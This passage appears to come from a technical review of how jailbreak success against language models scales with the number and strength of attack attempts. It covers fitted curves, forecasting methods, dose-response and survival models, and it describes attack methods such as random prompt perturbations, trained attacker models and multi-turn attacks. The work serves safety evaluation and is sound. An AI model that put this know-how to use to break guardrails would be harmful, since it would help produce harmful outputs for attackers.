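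The derivation also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the 2024 data, with an unbroken share that fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every request to this model broke within the allowed number of attempts, so the set had no tail of nearly impossible requests. If the smallest p in a set is well above zero, the decline becomes exponential once the easier requests have broken, at a rate set by that smallest p.

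This must eventually happen with any finite test set whose requests all have a p above zero, because one of them has the smallest p. A power law can describe the results only while a fair number of requests remain unbroken. The shape of the tail is also disputed. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues for a log-normal spread of p across requests, under which the exponent slowly increases with N.

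The exponent depends on the choice of test requests as well as on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers deliberately choose items with a range of difficulty. Feng and colleagues caution that their fitted α and β apply only to the combination of requests, attack, model and judge they used. Adding requests that the model almost never answers would lower the exponent even if the guardrail stayed the same.

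### How two attacks swap ranks

If the exponent differs between two attack methods, the method that does worse on a single attempt can do better over many. Feng and colleagues found such a case when they tested two methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with 159 requests from HarmBench. One method used a language model trained to write attack text, and the other made random changes to the request. The trained model had the higher success rate at first, but the random changes overtook it at about 15 attempts.

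Their fitted parameters show why. The figures in the table for 1, 10 and 100 attempts follow from putting these parameters into the exact formula:

| | Trained attack model | Random changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| β | 0.44 | 2.14 |
| ASR@1, from the formula | 26.7% | 14.7% |
| ASR@10, from the formula | 48.8% | 49.7% |
| ASR@100, from the formula | 64.6% | 77.3% |
| ASR@1,000, from the formula | 75.5% | 90.3% |
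| ASR@1,000, measured | 75.2% | 92.6% |

The trained model tends to work either almost every time or almost never. According to the fitted distribution, its success probability is above 90% for about 11% of the requests, compared with about 0.2% for the random changes. But its success probability is below 1 in 1,000 for about 26% of the requests, compared with 11% for the random changes. The trained model therefore breaks many requests early and then progresses slowly. It needs about 76 times as many attempts to halve the number of unbroken requests, while the random changes need about 6.5 times as many.

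The formula predicts the swap but puts it at about nine attempts instead of 15. The two curves stay within about four percentage points of each other over that range, so a small error in the fit greatly changes where they cross. This comparison doesn't show how well such fits predict success rates beyond the data.

In Feng and colleagues' formula, N^(−α) falls more slowly when α is small, so reaching a high success rate takes more attempts. At one point, however, they write that a small α means that risk grows rapidly with N, which contradicts the formula.

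For both methods, the exponent depends on the model being attacked. Against Llama 3.1 8B, with the same judge, the trained model had an α of 1.44, the highest in the study, and reached 100% success at 1,000 attempts. This may be because its developers had trained it on HarmBench requests with the closely related Llama 3 8B. With an α of 1.44, making ten times as many attempts leaves less than 4% of the previously unbroken requests still unbroken, compared with 69% for the same attack on GPT-4.1-mini.

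The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. With the random changes, the fitted ASR@1 was 14.7% for GPT-4.1-mini and 5.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, so GPT-4.1-mini looked weaker. At 1,000 attempts, the measured rates were 92.6% for GPT-4.1-mini and 97.6% for Llama, so Llama looked weaker. With a different judge, the two models were almost level, at 88.6% and 88.0%. All these comparisons give both sides the same number of attempts, although an attempt with one method may take far more resources than one with another.

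## How far can a curve fitted to a few attempts be trusted?

Making 1,000 attempts at each of 159 requests takes 159,000 attempts, and a judge has to label every response. Making 100 attempts per request and extrapolating takes a tenth of the attempts and labels. The forecast then depends mostly on the requests for which all 100 attempts failed, and the tester knows little about their compliance probabilities except that they are probably low.

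### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

The simplest forecast estimates p for each request as its share of successful attempts, puts that estimate into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ and averages the results. If a request has had no successes, its estimated p is zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed. That prediction can be wrong, because a request with p = 0.5% has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts but less than a 1% chance of none in 1,000.

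Feng and colleagues avoid this with a method they call SABER, which estimates the spread of p across the whole test set. If p follows a Beta distribution, the chance that a request yields exactly k harmful responses in n attempts is

C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β).

This is the beta-binomial distribution, the average of the binomial distribution over all the values p might take. Multiplying these chances over all requests gives the likelihood of the data, and a computer searches for the α and β that maximize it. A request with no successes now counts as evidence that low values of p are common, without the assumption that its own p is zero.

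The plug-in forecast puts the fitted α and β into the power law derived earlier. The anchored forecast starts from the success rate measured at n attempts and takes only the exponent from the fit:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if 20% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast is that 20% × 0.1^0.4, or about 8%, will be unbroken after 1,000. Anchoring helps when the Beta curve fits the easy requests badly, because β drops out of the formula. The anchored version was usually more accurate, but the plug-in version did better on some short forecasts when the number of attempts varied between requests.

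To test the anchored forecast, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts per request for 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models and two judges. They drew 100 of those attempts at random for each request, forecast ASR@1,000 from them, and repeated this five times. The forecasts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simplest forecast. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 errors in its results table average 1.66, as the abstract says.)

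The 12.04 is easy to beat, because the simplest forecast counts any request that fails 100 times as one that will never succeed. SABER's forecasts were too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two, so they tended to make the guardrail look stronger than it was, which is the wrong kind of error for a safety test. In the worst case, the forecast was 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%.

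Errors in percentage points also look small whenever the success rate is close to 100%. In one combination, the forecast was 99.71% and the measured rate was 99.97%. The error was only 0.26 points, but the forecast share of unbroken requests (0.29%) was about ten times the measured share (0.03%).

Feng and colleagues also give a confidence interval for the anchored forecast. The interval allows for error in α, but not for error in the measured ASR@n or for the possibility that p does not follow a Beta distribution. The Beta distribution passed their test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations, but a test on 159 requests can miss moderate departures from that distribution, especially in the tail.

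*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a clear failure of the fitted curve with another attack. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many never succeeded in 100. Even with an extra parameter for requests with p = 0, the curve did not match the success rate already measured at 100 attempts, so the paper made no forecast beyond that. The fit did not use maximum likelihood, which may explain part of the mismatch.

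### Different futures from the same counts

An older method fits a straight line to the measured success rates on logarithmic axes and extends it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that this method did much worse than a beta-binomial fit and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. The points used to fit the line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much more precise than others.

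A line fitted to the first few attempts can also miss a slower decline that dominates later. Suppose the unbroken share after N attempts is 0.95/N + 0.05/N^0.1. It falls from 100% at one attempt to 13.5% at ten, and a straight line through those two points on log-log axes predicts 0.24% at 1,000. The true share there is 2.6%, because the second term, which is only 5% of the total at one attempt, makes up nearly all of it at 1,000.

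Better statistics cannot fully solve this problem. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that n attempts per request determine nothing about the spread of p beyond the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. ASR@N for any N above n also depends on the averages of higher powers. Testing more requests makes the first n averages more precise but does not reveal the others.

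A small version of their construction uses three attempts per request. In one test set, p is spread evenly between 0% and 100%. In the other, half the requests have p = 21.1% and half have 78.9%.

| | Evenly spread p | Two values of p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests with 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes in three attempts | 25% each | 25% each |
| Unbroken after 10 attempts | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| Unbroken after 100 attempts | 1.0% | practically none |

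The first set follows a power law and the second declines exponentially, but three attempts per request are too few to distinguish them, even with a million requests. Singh and Singh build a similar pair that gives the same counts for 64 attempts per request.

Records of 10,000 attempts per problem at maths and programming tasks show how much this matters in practice. An evaluator with only 16 attempts at each of an unlimited number of similar problems could narrow the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts only to a range. Across four datasets, the top of that range was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the bottom. With 64 attempts per problem, the range shrank to about 3% for two maths datasets and almost to a single value for a third, GSM8K. A few dozen more attempts per request can therefore help a great deal, although a real test set is too small to reach this precision.

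GSM8K also shows how a Beta curve can fail. One of its 127 problems had a success probability of 0.13%, and all the others were above 20%. A smooth curve fitted to such a set can't represent a single very hard problem, and the Beta forecast of the unsolved share was more than 85 times too low. For the other three datasets, the forecasts were somewhat too high.

Without any assumption about the spread of p, a measured ASR@n gives only wide limits on ASR at larger n. If 20% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts, the expected share still unbroken after 1,000 can be anywhere from 0.2¹⁰ (about one in ten million) to 20%. The full set of counts narrows this range, and any further narrowing comes from the assumed curve.

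### A barrier model with a drifting exponent

Biroli proposes a different curve, borrowed from the physics of glasses. An attempt succeeds if it gets over a barrier, and the barrier has two parts. For one variation of a request's prompt,

p = e^(−a − h/T),

with p capped at 1, where T is the temperature. The first part, a, is the same for every variation of a request. The second part, h, takes a new random value for each variation, from an exponential distribution whose rate b depends on the request. Across requests, a follows a normal distribution and b a log-normal one, meaning that log b is normal. The model has five parameters: the mean and spread of a, the mean and spread of log b, and the correlation between a and log b.

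At temperature 1, the average of p over all variations of a request is e^(−a) × b/(1 + b). Its negative logarithm, E = a + log(1 + 1/b), is the request's effective barrier. E is approximately normal across requests, so the average compliance probability is approximately log-normal. If each attempt uses a new variation, the results depend only on how this average is distributed across requests, whether or not the physical picture is right.

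A log-normal spread has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution. For the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli estimates that E has a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. This puts about 45% of requests at a p below 1 in 100, 7.7% below 1 in 1,000 and 0.31% below 1 in 10,000. The share falls by a factor of about 6 with the first tenfold drop in p and about 25 with the second. Under a Beta distribution, each tenfold drop at small p reduces the share by the same factor, 10^α.

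The requests still unbroken after N attempts are roughly those with p below 1/N, so in Biroli's model the unbroken share falls more and more steeply, with an exponent that slowly rises with N. A forecast with a fixed exponent would then predict too many unbroken requests, and most of SABER's errors were in that direction. Feng and colleagues note this bias but do not establish its cause.

Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, but ran the full experiment on only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That experiment used 400 requests from AdvBench, with 100 random variations of each request and 300 responses to each variation, for a total of 12 million responses per model. A separate run used 10,000 variations of each request, with one response to each variation. Biroli created the variations by adding random noise to the model's numerical representation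 of the prompt, which requires access to the model's internals.

Biroli fitted the barrier model, Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution and a straight power law to the first 100 variations, then used each fit to forecast the unbroken share for up to 10,000 variations. Biroli gives the average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts them into the factor by which a forecast typically missed. The labels come from one of two judge models, Granite Guardian or the HarmBench classifier, or from requiring both to agree.

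| Model | Labels | Barrier model | Beta distribution | Power law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Granite | 1.22 | 1.64 | about 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.55 | 2.62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Both | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Granite | 1.23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Both | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The barrier model did best in every row, and it also did better on requests left out of the fit. When Biroli fitted it to half of the requests and forecast the other half, its forecasts were off by a factor of 1.05 to 1.16 under the two stricter sets of labels, compared with 1.27 to 1.61 for the Beta distribution.

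However, the barrier model's fit used 300 responses to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 responses per request, three times as many as in the run it predicted. With that many responses, a tester can observe a compliance probability of 1 in 10,000 directly. Feng and colleagues had a harder task because they had only 100 responses per request.

The first row of the table is also weak evidence. For Qwen2.5-3B with Granite's labels, the barrier and Beta forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 variations. They differed only where the unbroken share was below 0.1%, less than half a request in a set of 400.

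The evidence from Qwen2.5-7B is better, because no single request accounted for most of the unbroken share until after 5,000 variations. With HarmBench labels, the measured exponent rose from 0.13 at 30 variations to 0.24 at 100, 0.53 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 3,000. The barrier model gave 0.13, 0.23, 0.48 and 0.63 at the same points. A Beta distribution also produces an exponent that rises at first, but it levels off at α once N is much larger than β. The continued rise beyond 1,000 is therefore stronger evidence against a Beta curve than the early rise.

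On a second set, of 200 requests from HarmBench, the choice of curve hardly mattered under the stricter labels. Between 86 and 135 of the requests never succeeded in any of 1,950 variations, and all three forecasts were accurate to within about 10%.

### New variations and new responses

Biroli's experiment counts variations and responses separately because they do different things. If an attacker tries N variations of a request and samples M responses to each, the chance that the request survives is

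[average of (1 − p)ᴹ over variations]ᴺ.

Suppose that half of the variations have p = 20% and the other half have p = 0. An attacker who makes ten attempts, each with a different variation, fails every time with probability 35%. If the attacker uses the same variation for all ten, that probability rises to 55%, because half of the time the attacker has picked a variation that never works.

ASR@1,000 is therefore ambiguous unless the tester states how the 1,000 attempts are divided between variations and responses. A forecast must also assume the same division as the data it is based on. In Biroli's model, the chance that every attempt at a given request fails falls exponentially with the number of variations, but only as a power law with the number of responses to one randomly chosen variation. Data from ten variations with 100 responses each would be a poor basis for forecasting the result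 of 1,000 variations, because ten are too few to estimate well how p differs between variations.

### The bend at large N

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a more abrupt departure from the power law. For plain requests, they found that the unbroken share fell roughly as C × N^(−ν), where C and ν are constants. When they added adversarial text to the prompts, it fell as

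C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN),

which is a power law at first and an exponential decline later. On logarithmic axes, the straight line bends downwards.

Their explanation is that without an attack, or with a weak one, some requests have a compliance probability p arbitrarily close to zero, so the power law continues. A strong attack raises p for every request, so even the safest requests have a minimum p above zero. When this minimum is small, μ is approximately equal to it. Halder and colleagues saw similar trends in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The small model Llama-3.2-3B showed a clear bend under attack, while a stronger commercial model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law.

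Biroli replies that any finite test set can produce the same bend, because its hardest request eventually dominates the curve. If the two hardest requests have p = 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500, their chances of being unbroken after 1,000 attempts are 37% and 14%. After 5,000 attempts, the chances are 0.7% and 0.005%, so the hardest request accounts for over 99% of the expected number still unbroken, and the curve is a simple exponential from then on.

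The curve bends at roughly N = 1/p for the hardest request, and a larger set usually contains a harder one. With the spread that Biroli fitted for Qwen2.5-7B, about one request in 40 has a p below 1 in 2,600, one in 400 below 1 in 11,000, and one in 4,000 below 1 in 37,000. The curve for a set of 40 requests would therefore typically bend after a few thousand attempts, and the curve for a set of 4,000 after tens of thousands, even with the same guardrail. Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests and found that the bend moved to larger N as the subsets grew.

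Judge errors can also produce a bend, because a judge that sometimes labels refusals as harmful gives every request a minimum apparent p. With Granite's labels, the bend for Qwen2.5-3B comes at about 100 attempts. Biroli checked by hand 97 responses that only Granite had labelled harmful, all to the 20 hardest requests, and found that two were harmful. With HarmBench labels, the bend in the fitted model comes at around 20,000 attempts, so the early bend comes largely from Granite's errors.

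Halder and colleagues could still be right, because Biroli used random noise while they used deliberately constructed text, which may leave no request with a p near zero. But their comparison of the same requests with and without an attack does not show which explanation is correct. An attack that raises every p also raises the p of the hardest request in the set, so the bend appears at a smaller N under both explanations.

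The cause of the exponential decline matters when someone applies the curve to new requests. For a fixed list of requests, the decline is real whatever its cause. But if it comes from the size of the list, a larger list will contain harder requests, and a forecast based on the decline will predict that they break sooner than they do.

### When later attempts differ from earlier ones

All these curves assume that each request keeps the same p, or the same mix of variations, from the first attempt to the last. They also assume that attempts are independent and that the attacker can keep making them.

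Requests with p = 0, which can never break, make the forecast too low even when these assumptions hold. In the earlier example, 20% of requests were unbroken after 100 attempts and the forecast for 1,000 was 8%. If half of those unbroken requests have p = 0 and the rest follow the same power law, the share falls only to 14%. More attempts may not show whether p is zero or just very small. In one programming dataset that Singh and Singh used, 87 of 140 problems had no success in 10,000 attempts. The estimated unsolved share after 1,000 attempts was 71.3% when their success probabilities were treated as zero and 67.8% when small positive values were allowed.

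Kazdan and colleagues exclude attackers who learn from refusals, and Biroli's model does not cover them either. If learning raises p over time, a forecast from independent attempts will be too low. The forecast can also be too high, for example within a single conversation, where an earlier refusal becomes part of the text the model continues and may make another refusal more likely.

Account bans limit the number of attempts. Suppose the provider bans the account after any failed attempt with probability q. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds from that account is

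p / [p + (1 − p)q].

If each attempt has a chance p = 0.1% of succeeding and q = 1% of getting the account banned, the chance of succeeding before a ban is about 9%. Without bans, success would be certain in the long run. An attacker can open new accounts, but each one takes time and perhaps money. A tester whose account is exempt from bans measures only the model and its filters, not the protection that bans add.

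Providers also change their systems. If a patch lowers p from 1% to 0.1% after 100 attempts, the guardrail has about a 15% chance of refusing all 1,000 attempts at a request, compared with 0.004% without the patch. An update that weakens the guardrail lowers that chance. If the provider updates the system during a long test, the fitted curve describes neither version.

A forecast also applies only to requests like those in the fit. On HarmBench, with Granite's labels, Biroli found that the average effective barrier ranged from 2.6 to 3.8 across six categories of request. That corresponds to a roughly threefold difference in typical compliance probability, so changing the mix of categories would change the curve. Fitting to fewer requests from the same set also makes the forecast somewhat less accurate. When Feng and colleagues fitted their model to 40 of their 159 requests, the average error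 rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

### Which data would separate the rival curves?

The curves differ most where few requests remain unbroken, so a test that separates them needs many requests. If one curve predicts that 1% will be unbroken after 10,000 attempts and another predicts 0.5%, a set of 400 requests should have about four left under the first curve and two under the second, too small a difference to detect reliably. A set of 10,000 should have about 100 left under the first and 50 under the second. The tester can stop attacking each request once an attempt succeeds, so most of the attempts would go to the hard requests.

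The tester should measure the exponent over successive ranges, such as 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000 attempts, while many requests have yet to succeed. A Beta distribution predicts that the exponent will level off, whereas a log-normal distribution predicts that it will keep rising. The tester also needs to record the order of the attempts, because a success rate that changes during the run suggests learning, patches or some other dependence.

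Repeating the analysis on random subsets of different sizes would help settle the dispute about the bend. If the bend moves to larger N as the subsets grow, it comes from the hardest request in each subset, while a bend that stays in place suggests either a true minimum p or a judge that wrongly labels a steady share of responses as harmful. Checking by hand the successes on the requests that took the most attempts to break would show whether the judge is at fault. Biroli has done both checks for random noise. Doing them for the adversarial text that produced Halder and colleagues' bend would be the most direct test of their explanation.

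## How does the chance of refusal change when each attempt is made stronger?

The forecasts so far vary only the number of attempts and keep the compliance probability p of each attempt the same. An attacker can also raise p by making each attempt stronger, for example by stretching the request over a longer conversation, surrounding it with more text, spending more computation on the wording or using a more capable model to write it.

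Published success rates often combine the effects of stronger attempts and more attempts. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five multi-turn attack methods on 159 HarmBench requests, first with each method's original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the model, then with at most 10 exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. On GPT-5, a method that can restart with a new plan succeeded on 56.6% of requests with the larger budget and 31.8% with the smaller one. A method that keeps to one strategy succeeded on 24.1% and 24.8%, so most of the first method's advantage came from extra search. On GPT-4o, the first method led by 87.9% to 74.2% with the larger budget but trailed by 71.7% to 79.3% with the smaller one.

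### The dose-response curve

Toxicologists give groups of animals different doses of a substance and plot the share that respond. Researchers in psychophysics, the study of perception, do the same with the brightness of a light or the loudness of a tone. A common model for such data is

logit P = a + b × log(dose),

where logit P is log[P/(1 − P)], the logarithm of the odds. For a guardrail, P is the chance that one attempt of a given strength yields a harmful answer. The intercept a fixes P at a dose of 1, and the slope b determines how fast the odds grow with the dose. P reaches one half at a dose of e^(−a/b), the median effective dose or ED50.

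Suppose that P is 1% at dose 1, so the odds are 1 to 99. If b = 1, the odds are proportional to the dose. At dose 10 they are 10 to 99, which makes P about 9%, and they become even at dose 99. Other slopes give very different results from the same starting point:

| Dose | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 3.1% | 9.2% | 50.3% |
| 100 | 9.2% | 50.3% | 99.0% |
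| 1,000 | 24.2% | 91.0% | over 99.9% |
| ED50 | 9,801 | 99 | 9.95 |

A test at dose 1 alone would rate these three guardrails as equally strong.

Exam designers use the same kind of curve, with a student's ability as the dose. In the simplest version, which *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) describes, a student has an even chance of answering correctly when ability equals the question's difficulty, so difficulty plays the part of the ED50. A fuller version, which *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) uses, adds a parameter for guessing, because even a student who knows nothing gets some multiple-choice questions right. Guessing gives the curve a floor above zero. With a ceiling as well, the model becomes

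P = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^−(a + b × log(dose))).

A guardrail's curve needs a floor above 0% if the model sometimes answers the plain request, or if the judge sometimes labels refusals as harmful. It needs a ceiling below 100% if a filter stops some answers whatever the attacker does, or if the model lacks the knowledge to help. With a ceiling of 40%, no dose brings P to one half, so the ED50 does not exist.

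In psychophysics, a "threshold" is usually the dose at which P reaches some chosen value, such as one half, but in toxicology it often means a dose below which nothing happens. *SafeDialBench* (2025) reports that safety scores stayed stable for three or four turns of a conversation and then declined sharply. This resembles a threshold in the toxicological sense, though a smooth curve can look much the same. For example, with an ED50 of five turns and b = 6, P is 4% at the third turn, 21% at the fourth, 50% at the fifth and 75% at the sixth.

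### Three curves that agree where the data are

The logit is one of several link functions, which convert a probability into a quantity that can follow a straight line. The probit uses the normal distribution, and the complementary log-log is log(−log(1 − P)). The table shows one curve for each link, and all three pass through 1% at dose 1. The slope is 1 for the logit and the complementary log-log, and 1 per tenfold increase in dose for the probit.

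| Dose | Logit | Probit | Complementary log-log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.010% | 0.0008% | 0.010% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 50.3% | 37.2% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 91.0% | 75.0% | over 99.9% |

The choice of link matters most when someone extrapolates. A tester with data at doses 1 and 10 would need tens of thousands of attempts to tell these curves apart, but they differ greatly at dose 1,000, and the probit curve is about 13 times lower than the others at dose 0.01.

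The complementary log-log link has a special role when the dose is the number of attempts. Rearranging the earlier formula for N independent attempts, P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and taking logarithms gives −log(1 − P) = N × [−log(1 − p)]. Taking them again gives

log(−log(1 − P)) = log N + log(−log(1 − p)).

This is a straight line with a slope of exactly 1 when plotted against log N. The last column of the table gives an example with p = 1%.

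A slope below 1 means that the attempts are not independent and identical. In the earlier example, where p followed a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the slope for the whole test set is 0.74 between 1 and 10 attempts, 0.41 between 10 and 100, and 0.23 between 100 and 1,000. Each single request still has a slope of 1, so the lower slope comes entirely from variation in p between requests. Dependence between attempts can also lower the slope, for example when a model at a low temperature keeps giving the same refusal. An attacker who learns from refusals raises it. Since this learning and the variation between requests can cancel out, a slope of 1 for a whole test set does not show that the attempts were independent.

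No such argument fixes the slope when the attacker makes each attempt stronger. It has to come from measurement.

### One prompt's curve and the average curve

Prompts differ in how readily they get a harmful answer, and a mixed-effects logistic regression estimates this spread along with everything else. It gives each prompt its own intercept, which it treats as a random draw from a normal distribution:

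logit P = fixed effects + prompt effect + rater effect.

The fixed effects are the factors of interest, such as the model under attack or the dose.

Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, fitted a regression of this kind to a human red-teaming study. Twenty-six people wrote 726 adversarial prompts, half text only and half combining text with an image. Each prompt was sent to four models, and 17 annotators rated the 2,904 responses for harm. The prompt effects had a variance of 3.67 on the logit scale (a standard deviation of 1.92), compared with 0.43 for the rater effects. If a typical prompt succeeds 10% of the time, a prompt one standard deviation above it on that scale succeeds 43% of the time, and a prompt one standard deviation below it succeeds 1.6% of the time.

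The variance of 3.67 probably includes some random variation in the models' responses. Each model answered each prompt only once, and about 16 annotators rated that response. A harmful answer that the model would rarely repeat therefore counts as about 16 harmful ratings. The regression has no separate term for the individual response, so it attributes some of this random variation to the prompt and makes the differences between models look more certain than they are.

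When prompts have different intercepts, the average of their curves is flatter than any one of them. The easy prompts start to yield at low doses and the hard ones hold out until high doses, so the average rises over a wider range. For a logistic curve with normally distributed prompt effects of variance σ², the average slope is smaller by a factor of about

1/√(1 + 0.346σ²),

which is 0.66 for a variance of 3.67. Applying this spread to the earlier example with b = 1 gives:

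| Dose | Typical prompt | Average over prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 4% |
| 10 | 9% | 19% |
| 99 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 81% |

The slope in the average column understates how much a stronger attack helps against a particular request. Near the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in dose multiplies the odds of success by 10 for each prompt but by only about 4.6 in the average.

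Van Doren and Ford did not vary a dose, but their results show the same gap between the typical prompt and the average. The regression gives a success probability for a typical prompt to each model. Shrinking these estimates by the factor of 0.66 brings them close to the success rates measured over all prompts:

| Model | Typical prompt | After shrinking | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.8% | 9% | 11% |
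| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 15% | 19% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 30.9% | 37% | 39% |
| Pixtral 12B | 71.5% | 65% | 62% |

For Claude, the typical prompt's success probability is about a quarter of the average rate, because a minority of prompts are easy and produce most of the successes. A report that doesn't say which figure it gives can mislead readers by a factor of about four.

Model testers can separate differences between prompts from chance variation in the response to a single prompt, because they can send the same prompt at the same strength a hundred times. Toxicologists usually can't do the same for animals, because they can't repeat a lethal dose on the same animal. With enough repetitions at several strengths, testers can also let the slope vary between prompts. Biroli's barrier model does something similar by giving each request separate terms for its baseline resistance and its susceptibility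 to attack.

### Attacker capability as the dose

The largest experiment that fits a curve of this kind uses the attacker's ability as the dose. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had 22 open models, stripped of their own refusals, attack 29 target models, for more than 600 pairs in all. Each pair used 50 HarmBench requests and several attack methods, and the researchers kept the success rate of the best method. They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, and defined the gap as logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score). The median fit was

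logit(ASR) = −0.79 + 1.73 × gap.

The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the attacker's odds of a correct answer to the target's. With that ratio as the dose, the median curve is the dose-response equation with a = −0.79 and b = 1.73. On this curve, an attacker as capable as its target succeeds on 31% of requests. The success rate reaches one half when the ratio is about 1.6, as when the attacker scores 61% and the target 50%. The most capable attacker in the study scored about 62%. By the same curve, it would succeed on about 9% of requests to a target that scores 80% and about 2% to one that scores 90%.

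A curve fitted to targets from one model family, Qwen2.5, also predicted the success rates against leading closed models reasonably well. The closed models were all more capable than every attacker, so this comparison tests only the low end of the curve. Four early Llama models, which the median fit excludes, were much harder to break than expected from their capability scores, so safety training evidently matters separately from general capability.

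These success rates allow up to 25 attempts per request, so they depend on the number of attempts as well as the strength of each one. If every attempt at every request had the same chance of success p, a success rate of 31% in 25 attempts would correspond to a p of only 1.5%. Stronger attack methods also worked across larger gaps and had steeper curves.

Panfilov and colleagues use the median curve to forecast that human red teamers will succeed less often as models improve, assuming that a human would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. This is a long extrapolation because it uses exam scores as a proxy for skill at persuading a model, and because people carry what they learn from one request to the next, which the tested attacks did not do.

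### Turns until the first harmful answer

In a conversation, each turn gives the model another chance to produce a harmful answer, but an attacker who needs only one cares about the first. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse, suits this problem. Its central quantity is the hazard h(t), the chance that the first harmful answer comes at turn t, given that none came earlier. The chance that a conversation is still unbroken after t turns is

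S(t) = [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(t)].

*TRACE* (2026) uses this product to derive a lower bound that holds even if the turns are not independent. If the hazard is at least 2% at every turn, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 20 turns is at least 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%.

The hazard can differ greatly from the share of responses that are unsafe at a given turn. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models in 4,000 three-turn conversations with users who said they intended to treat themselves medically. In the table, the hazards for turns 2 and 3 include only conversations that were fully safe at turn 1. The turn 3 hazard is calculated from the published counts.

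| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe responses, all conversations | 26.4% | 63.0% | 53.1% |
| Hazard | 26.4% | 53.7% | 16.6% |

At turn 3, more than half of all responses were unsafe, but most of them came in conversations that already contained an unsafe response. Altogether, 71.6% of conversations contained at least one. If the turns had been independent, the rates in the first row would imply 87%.

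The hazard can fall from turn to turn even if the model has not become more careful, because the conversations most likely to fail do so first and leave the more resistant ones. The same happens with repeated attempts at a set of requests. The hazard also depends on the content of the turn. At turn 2 of *TAF-MED*, it ranged from 21.5% to 79.9% depending on the kind of follow-up question.

Some conversations end before anything harmful happens. These are censored observations: the tester knows only that the first harmful answer would have come later, if ever. Suppose that 20 of 100 conversations break by turn 5, another 40 stop there unbroken because their scripts are short, and 10 of the remaining 40 break by turn 10. Counting the short ones as safe gives a failure rate of 30%, and leaving them out gives 50%. The Kaplan-Meier estimator instead multiplies the share that survived each period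 among the conversations still running:

S = (1 − 20/100) × (1 − 10/40) = 0.6.

The estimated failure rate is therefore 40%. This is right only if the short scripts, had they continued, would have been about as risky as the long ones.

*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies this estimator to conversations of up to ten turns with models that accept images, and counts the first turn with a safety score below 2, on a scale from −3 to 3, as the failure. The paper reports that the safety pass rate of one small model trained on single-turn data fell from 73% on single-turn tests to 27% on multi-turn ones. But the two kinds of test have different pass marks. A conversation passes only if its safety score averages at least 2.8 out of 3, which leaves almost no room for a lapse. A model that passed each turn independently 73% of the time would get through six turns without a lapse only 15% of the time, so the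 drop doesn't by itself show that the model became less safe as conversations went on.

Censoring also makes it misleading to plot success against how long each conversation lasted. In *PsychoPass* (2026), the attacker stopped after a success or after eight turns. About 70% of attacks succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, and every failure lasted eight turns. Long conversations in such data look safer than short ones only because the attacker stops after succeeding.

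In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) count attack plans instead of turns. They tried up to ten plans, each with up to ten turns, on 176 harmful prompts to AI agents, and plotted the share of prompts broken so far after each plan. Because every unbroken prompt is censored at the same point, this Kaplan-Meier curve is the same as the attack success rate after each number of plans. They summarise the curve by adding up its ten values. For an agent that breaks on 60% of prompts, the sum is 6 if all the breaks come with the first plan and 0.6 if they all come with the tenth.

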